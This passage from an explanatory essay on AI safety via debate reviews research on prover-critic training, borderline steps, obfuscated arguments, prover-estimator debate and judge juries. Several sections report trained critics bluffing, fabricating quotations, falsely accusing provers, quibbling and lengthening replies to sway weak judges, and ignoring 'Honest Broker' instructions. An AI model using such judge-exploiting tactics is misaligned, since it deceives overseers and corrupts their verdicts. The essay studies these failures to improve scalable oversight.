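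The two-point gain in accuracy is small, but Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the prover to write solutions.

They also tried a version without a critic, in which the prover wrote its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. They suspect that the format diverted the prover's effort from the maths.

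It is still unclear whether the critic also has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics not trained alongside the prover did no better than the baseline. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by picking the best of many samples and found that optimizing the critic added little.

### Objections that win without being right

A critic rewarded for winning has the same kind of incentive as the prover. When half of all judges accept a step, the lenient judges side with the prover and the strict ones with the critic, whether or not the step is valid.

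The earlier selection arithmetic also applies to the critic. If 10% of its objections to sound arguments attack a borderline step, and those objections persuade judges ten times as often as the rest, two rounds of training raise their share to about 92%. The critic then mostly attacks honest arguments at their borderline steps, which an honest prover often can't avoid.

Kenton and colleagues saw something like this happen. Their critic learned to point out steps that the prover really had skipped, as intended, but it also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic still earned some reward for them because its reward was the share of votes it won. A reward based on the majority verdict would have given it almost nothing for these quibbles.

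Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. In one version, the critic's instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved no differently from a critic that Kenton and colleagues had told to argue against every solution.

In one of their transcripts, the critic bluffs and overlooks a better objection. The task was to find the values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The prover answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the prover had contradicted itself about when its equation applied, and the judge rightly dismissed this. But *x* = 1/4 gives the terms −2, 0, 0, which form a geometric sequence only if the ratio can be zero, and some definitions exclude that. The step from "the ratio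 is 0" to "the sequence is geometric" is therefore borderline, and stating a definition would settle it, but the critic never mentioned the step.

Critics can bluff a weaker judge more easily. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely accused the prover of misreading the question, often in bold or capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the prover reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the prover's accuracy. Replies can therefore help when the critic has been trained to win, even though they added nothing in the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran without training.

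In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge in this way unless developers restrict them. They settled on limits of 50 to 150 words. The limits work, but some objections take more than 150 words to explain, perhaps including the subtle ones that a weak judge most needs.

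Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a similar outcome. Training debaters on maths with a weaker judge made the provers more accurate, but the critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The models had nearly mastered the problems before training, so the results may not carry over to harder problems.

In a companion post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, because developers would keep only the prover's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They were less happy with the critic's actual output, which included many crude attempts to browbeat the judge. Their argument is reasonable for maths, where the prover can learn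 to write solutions that survive any objection, but weaker for plain-language arguments. If a true conclusion depends on a borderline step that no premise can repair, the prover can't escape a relentless critic by reasoning better and can only claim less.

Invented objections also seem to be easier in some subjects than in others. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic was free to agree, but it wrongly attacked a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. They think this is because a false claim about a puzzle's rule soon clashes with the worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can convince a judge who isn't running it. Everyday arguments have no worked examples, so invented objections would probably do at least as well there.

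The voting rule affects how often an invented objection succeeds. Suppose the objection persuades each judge 10% of the time, and five judges decide independently. If any judge can veto the step, the objection succeeds 41% of the time. If a majority decides, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. A majority vote is weak against gaps that judges miss on their own, but a critic can point those gaps out. If 90% of judges reject a step once they have heard about its gap, a majority of five rejects it 99% of the time. The critic doesn't improve either rule for gaps the judges already know about, and a step that divides judges evenly still passes a majority vote half the time.

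### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its point, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Elasky and colleagues placed it mostly on the critic. They told the judge to mark a program wrong only on the basis of a specific input on which it failed, and to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe their protocol as conservative, because the prover has to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

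Placing the burden of proof on the critic works well for programs, because one failing input is decisive and anyone can run it. For an inference like "the engineer signed the report, so the engineer read it", a counterexample is easy to find, since everybody knows that people sign reports they haven't read. If a possible exception were enough, the critic would defeat every everyday inference. If the critic had to show that *this* engineer did not read *this* report, it would nearly always lose, since it may never have seen the firm's files.

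A fairer arrangement would split the burden between critic and prover. The critic would have to name the step, describe a specific way it could fail, and say what evidence would settle the matter. The prover would then have to produce that evidence, narrow the claim, or concede. Pointing out that the engineer had signed 40 reports that afternoon would meet the critic's requirement, but saying that people are sometimes careless would not.

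Unclear wording may need its own rule. Elasky and colleagues told the judge to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous problem. That is fair to the prover when somebody else wrote the problem, but when the prover chose the unclear words, it is safer to require the step to hold on every reasonable reading. Similarly, courts may read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it.

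Judges also need to know what provers may leave unproved. Kenton and colleagues let provers use standard facts from an undergraduate maths degree without proof, but counted a solution as wrong if it cited an advanced result without proving it. This rule settles most cases, although the judge still had to decide which results were advanced. An equivalent rule for the bridge argument might allow common knowledge about how offices work and require a source for any claim about this firm.

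Some doubt will remain after both sides have done their part, and it has to be resolved against one of them. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error in training, because it teaches the prover that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. This is a good reason to resolve the remaining doubt against the prover. But a prover that repeatedly loses reward for sound arguments because of unavoidable borderline steps will learn to avoid the questions that need them.

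Telling the judge to be suspicious is a poor way to place the burden on the prover. Elasky and colleagues' original instructions told the judge to treat the prover's defense as biased and to work through an example independently. When they removed these instructions and the rules about proof and doubt, their Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. In one case under the original instructions, the prover and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the line above it prevented. Removing the same text made the gpt-oss-20B judge worse, partly because it then produced more verdicts in an unreadable format, so developers would have to test any such instructions on the judge they plan to use.

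## How this differs from other failures of debate

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. A prover facing a critic is one version of debate.

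### One verdict for a whole argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) shows how a debate can save the judge work. An AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second system objects that one function returns the wrong value for one input. The first system traces the function line by line, and the second disputes a line that calls a software library. The first quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

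Each exchange narrows the debate to one disputed claim. If the main claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, there are 10,000 basic claims at the bottom, and the judge rules on one of them. When the smaller claims together would establish the larger ones, a false main claim means at least one claim at every level is false, and the opponent can steer the debate toward it. If all the claims are true, the opponent has no false claim to pick.

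Debate works if the opponent can find the false claim and the judge recognizes that it is false. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't find the claim. When judges share an error, the opponent can find the claim, but the judge doesn't accept that it is false. When the claim is borderline, the opponent can point to the right step, but the verdict depends on who is judging. If half of all judges accept the step, an honest prover and a lying one both win half of the debates that end there, so training on those verdicts doesn't favor honesty.

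Debate can even improve a bad argument's chances. At the invented acceptance rates, about 25% of judges accept all four steps of the bridge argument if their verdicts on different steps are independent. In a debate, the opponent would dispute the weakest step, from "needed attention" to "unsafe", and the judge would rule only on that step. The prover would then win 60% of the time.

Long honest arguments have the opposite problem. Suppose one basic claim in a thousand is borderline, and half of judges accept each borderline claim. An argument with 100 basic claims has a 90% chance of containing no borderline claims, but one with 10,000 will contain about ten. An opponent who finds one can beat a sound argument half the time, unless the prover can repair the step. The longest arguments are therefore the most vulnerable, and they are also the ones people most need a shortcut for checking.

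*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) provides the closest evidence that a disputed reading can decide a debate. The researchers read 12 debates on the TruthfulQA question set in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer. The researchers picked these debates because the judge had failed, so the sample can't show how often this happens. The researchers also didn't ask other judges, who might have split or all made the same mistake.

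### Three failures compared

| | Borderline step | Shared error | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the opponent point to the flaw? | Yes, at once | Often, but judges dismiss the objection | No |
| What do the verdicts look like? | Judges split, and asking more of them does not end the split | Judges agree and are wrong | Judges find no fault with the steps they examine |
| Who can detect the problem? | Anyone who asks enough judges about the same step | Someone with an answer key or another outside check | Sometimes both debaters, through a separate test that doesn't locate the flaw |
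| What helps? | A fixed standard, quoted definitions, a verdict of "not shown" | Judges with different weaknesses, arguments that reach the conclusion by several routes | Probabilities instead of a pinpointed flaw, arguments that tolerate some doubt |

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A fixed standard of proof doesn't help anyone find a hidden flaw, and a larger panel doesn't correct an error that everyone on it makes. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly treat biased judgment, contested values and limited expertise as separate limits on human supervision of AI.

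The categories can overlap. If most judges have missed one reading of "needed attention", the step looks like a shared error until the opponent explains the ambiguity, after which it may turn out to be borderline.

### Errors that survive an objection

Debate should remove errors that judges merely overlooked, because the opponent can point them out. The errors that remain are the ones judges make even after hearing the objection. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes some of these. It also examines 12 failed debates about logic puzzles, 11 of which failed because the judge made logical mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information.

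Debaters may also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate, written by language models, about who was guilty in a short detective story. In most debates, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick in the judge's mind. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

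The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The effect may be larger than ordinary rewriting would produce, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and moved none away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no debater could answer the new fallacies. The experiment shows that judges respond to style, but it didn't test whether an alert opponent could have prevented the shift in verdicts.

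An 8.6-point shift is also much smaller than the shift a shared error would cause. Most judges presumably reached the verdict they would have reached anyway, so a panel would still have disagreed. But training could enlarge such an effect by rewarding whatever style sways judges. Kenton and colleagues found that their debaters learned to exploit the judge unless word limits prevented it. They also note that their judge and debaters had similar designs. A person overseeing a far stronger system might fail in different ways.

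### Irving's allowance for errors in unknown places

In 2025 Irving proposed a change to debate that would tolerate some shared errors. Irving treats human judgment as an oracle, which a procedure can ask questions but can't look inside. The oracle's answers to the same question may vary, and asking several times removes the random variation. But if the oracle is reliably wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

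The changed rules let the opponent mark at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. When the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent can replace the human answer with any other answer. If both sides play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, the prover wins only with an argument that would hold up under any set of errors of that size. In the bridge example, if the prover had three separate routes to the conclusion that the engineer knew, it could lose one and still reach that conclusion.

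A complete list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the opponent at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would mark that question. The overseer can then sample questions to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. The frozen copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving had no full solution to this.

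The limit also depends on which set of questions the share is measured over. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but the debaters choose the questions in a debate, and trained debaters might steer toward strange ones that all fall within that 1%. Similarly, if the argument about approval training is right, borderline steps could be uncommon in ordinary reasoning and still very common in a trained prover's arguments.

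Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions people would ask such a system have no known answers. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop being useful for their task, then lower it a little. Irving acknowledged that this would set ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

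Another objection in the same exchange concerned a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. If the opponent can choose its marks after hearing the main question, it can mark every question relevant to that program, since those are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. The bridge argument has the same weakness because questions about one firm's cable are a tiny share of what people get asked. The opponent could mark all of them and defeat any argument about the firm, true or false.

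An opponent could also use its marks on borderline steps, and the prover would then have to argue without them. But ε would have to be at least as large as the share of questions that are borderline. If that share were close to one in five, the proportion of sentence pairs that split Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters into two groups, few everyday arguments would hold up against an opponent that could change that many answers.

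### Flaws that nobody can find

The standard example of an obfuscated argument comes from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020 after it appeared in debate experiments. The example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest prover claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten parts, and says that none of them contains a factor.

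At least one of these claims is false, and both debaters can know that, but neither can tell which one. The opponent has to guess, and after each guess the prover splits the chosen part again. To a judge, an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere looks much like an opponent who has no case. If somebody named a factor, one division would settle the matter and no competent judge would disagree. In the bridge argument, any opponent can name the doubtful steps in seconds, but the disagreement continues.

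An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscation by requiring the prover to write out the full argument in enough detail for a human to check. An honest opponent with limited computing power can then always win, but the protocol gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written down.

Their newer protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, keeps the saving by changing the opponent's task. The opponent, now an *estimator*, assigns probabilities to the prover's smaller claims and never has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and says which. The debate continues with that claim, and a human checks only the last claim. The prover earns reward mainly for getting the original answer right and for identifying the estimator's misjudgments.

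Suppose a dishonest prover divides its argument into 100 claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 1% chance of being false. The prover can only guess, so it will almost certainly choose a true claim, where the estimator is off by just 0.01. If the prover divides that claim into 100 parts in the same way, the estimator can give each part a 0.01% chance of being false. The next part the prover picks will almost certainly be true, so the estimator will be off by only 0.0001. The prover gains very little from such errors, although the estimator never located the flaw.

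Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep any dishonest prover's average reward low in this way, using not too much more computation than the prover. In their bound, the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can offer only a few claims at a time. The result is theoretical, and they leave experiments with language models to later work.

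### What stability demands of an honest prover

Estimators can also hinder honest provers by expressing modest doubt about many true claims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims cause only small errors about the conclusion. If each smaller claim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρδ, however the errors are distributed. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to these errors.

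The bridge argument needs all four of its steps. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion has a 40% chance of losing its support, so ρ is 4. If any two of three pieces of evidence would be enough, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is again 4.

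An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. With d = 3, the guarantee is about 0.2 if ρ is 1.5 but only 1/256 if ρ is 4. The prover can win or lose at most 1 in the final round, so for long chains of necessary steps the honest prover's advantage may be too small to train on efficiently. Stability affects only completeness, so if an argument is unstable, an honest prover may go unrewarded, but the guarantee against dishonest provers still holds.

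A borderline step causes a different problem. Stability measures how far errors about the steps can spread to the conclusion, which assumes that every step at the bottom has a right answer. In the protocol, the human verdict supplies that answer. If an overseer used the majority's verdict, the mathematics would still hold, but the prover would learn what most judges accept. The step from "needed attention" to "unsafe" would count as true because 60% of judges accept it.

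The overseer could instead draw a judge at random for each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't analyze this case in their main result, but the outcome can be worked out from their reward rules. Suppose the whole dispute depends on that one step, and the estimator gives it a probability of 0.6. If the prover objects that this is too low, it gains 0.4 when the judge accepts the step, which happens 60% of the time, and loses 0.6 otherwise. Its average reward is zero, as it is if the prover objects that 0.6 is too high.

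The remaining reward is the one the prover receives at the start for agreeing with a random draw from the estimator's opening probability. The prover gets this reward 60% of the time if it says the cable was unsafe and 40% of the time if it says the cable was safe. These odds don't depend on the true state of the cable, so training would teach the prover to side with the majority of judges. The estimator can stop the prover from exploiting the judges' disagreement, but their verdicts still wouldn't be evidence about the cable.

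### Fifteen documents with the same weakness

A prover can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this works if the evidence is independent enough that each piece leads judges to the right answer with high probability, even given how they judged the others. They warn that the protocol can't check this condition, so an overseer would have to establish it another way.

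*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a student who asked readers to check the reasoning, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are not independent. Suppose that each of 15 documents is misleading 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of the documents will be misleading about 0.003% of the time. If all 15 rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote fails 10% of the time, and adding more documents that rely on that source doesn't help. Checking the documents one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each still has a 10% error rate.

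A partial blind spot can do more damage than one of this kind, which the post argues is the worst case. If a hidden flaw appears 18.75% of the time and then spoils a random eight of the 15 documents, each document is still misleading 10% of the time, but the vote now fails 18.75% of the time, nearly twice as often as with the single bad source. The errors are also less correlated than before, so an overseer who looked only at the correlation would think this evidence was safer.

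The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on the vote when the correlation is too high. It acknowledges that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first. Correlation is still worth measuring because a high value is a clear warning, but the example of the eight documents shows that a lower value does not prove safety.

Borderline steps can link pieces of evidence in the same way. If 15 emails all say that the cable "needed attention", a judge who takes the phrase to mean "unsafe" will probably accept them all, while a judge who thinks of peeling paint will reject them all. A majority vote over the emails would then be no more informative than a single email. A lenient judge would have a similar effect on evidence of different kinds, accepting each weak item for the same reason. But the emails' shared weakness is easy to see, so the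 opponent can point it out and ask for evidence that doesn't use the phrase, such as a photograph of the cable.

### The same debates before different judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a judge's earlier beliefs matter. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

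Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. When people read a debate and then judged a different statement about the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

Using language models as judges showed more clearly how much the judge can matter. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, then showed them the same debates. Copies with the true belief chose the right statement 93.4% of the time, and copies with the false belief 8.1% of the time. Before the debates, the figures were 91.4% and 13.1%, so debate moved both groups slightly further toward the beliefs they started with.

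This example shows that a transcript can lead to opposite verdicts before different judges, but it is artificial. The models were instructed to stay in character and also to change their minds if they heard good reasons, so the verdicts may partly reflect how they resolved that conflict. The statements also had right answers, so the disagreement was about facts and not about what follows from them.

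When the models were not assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. If so, it would help little on a borderline step where everyone already knows the objection.

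In a 2025 study of controversial claims, Rahman and colleagues divided judges by their beliefs in a similar way. According to Carro and colleagues, the language models given personas in that study judged better than both people and models without personas. In the 2026 experiments, models with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. Human judges gained more from debate in the 2026 study, but they started from lower accuracy. The two studies used different claims and methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether giving a model a point of view makes it a better judge.

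### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call it *judge hacking* when debaters win by exploiting judges' errors. As Carro and colleagues describe their work, they show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. They also argue that tests should let debaters seek out the claims on which judges are weakest.

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, and among people, independent voting worked best. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

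Judges in this experiment were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Confidence may be less informative on borderline steps. A judge who has thought of only one meaning of "needed attention" may feel more confident than a judge who has thought of both, and weighting votes by confidence would then favor the less careful judge.

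For language models, neither kind of voting produced a statistically significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring a panel of identical models to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The one clear improvement came in seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, where discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the mix of models or the personas caused the gain.

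In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. With three judges, minority judges abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This is weak evidence against the hope that truth has an advantage in argument. After the researchers accounted for differences in confidence, the gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.22), and the model may simply have been less likely to give up false beliefs it had been assigned.

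In the mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, and 11.1% of correct minority judges gave way compared with 27.8% of wrong ones. This fits the suggestion that varied juries are harder to mislead. But Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so the debaters could not look for the claims most likely to fool a particular jury. The results therefore describe average debates rather than the worst ones.

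A varied jury helps against a shared error if it includes somebody who doesn't make the error and can persuade the others. On a borderline step, a varied jury will include people on both sides, and the result may depend on whether the jury needs a majority or a unanimous vote.
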